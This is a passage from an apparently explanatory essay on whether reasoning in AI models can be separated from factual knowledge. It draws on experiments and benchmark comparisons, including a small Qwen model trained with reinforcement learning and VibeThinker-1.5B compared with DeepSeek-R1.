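In the other main experiment, a small Qwen model had to find which of several vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 89 to 93 percent with reinforcement learning alone, but fell to 80 percent when it imitated answers first. This supports the concern about imitation. But the model had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a developer could start without such text.

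### Whether reasoning can do without knowledge

The main objection to these proposals is that reasoning and knowledge may be too closely connected to separate. Han and colleagues give the example of a man who finds his coffee too hot to hold and pours it into another cup. Most people would expect him to choose porcelain over metal. They might work this out from how metal conducts heat, or they might remember what people usually drink coffee from. A reasoner may also store a conclusion it needs often, which turns the result of reasoning into knowledge. The researchers accept this but say a system should still be able to separate the two when it encounters something new.

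Looking things up doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system has to know what to look for. A doctor who has never heard that two drugs interact may have no reason to check. Gick and Holyoak's students had memorized the fortress story, yet most didn't use it to solve the radiation problem until they got a hint. A core that kept nearly all its knowledge in an outside store would face this difficulty much more often. It would resemble EMYCIN, which could work on many subjects but needed someone to supply the rules.

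Small reasoning models provide some evidence about how much knowledge different tests require. In November 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, and compared it with the original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The small model scored higher on two mathematics competitions, with 74.4 percent to DeepSeek-R1's 70.0 on the 2025 AIME and 50.4 to 41.7 on the other. On GPQA-diamond, whose science questions require much more specialized knowledge, it scored 46.7 percent, compared with 71.5 for DeepSeek-R1.

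This fits the idea that reasoning takes up little space and facts take up a lot. But VibeThinker was trained mainly on mathematics and programming, so it may be a specialist in those subjects. The Tiny Recursive Model is an even smaller specialist.

More recent results also suggest that small models lack more than facts. Inkling 2 Small, for example, is good at the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but fails almost completely at the games of ARC-AGI-3. Neither test requires much specialized knowledge, so a shortage of facts can't explain the difference.

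A fairer comparison would give a small model and a large one the same reference material in medicine, law and other subjects, and measure how much of the gap remained. Results from the edited OLMo model may indicate what would happen with simple questions. It lost up to a quarter of its accuracy when answering from memory, but kept nearly all of its original accuracy when the prompt included the relevant text. However, the researchers had chosen the right text for it.
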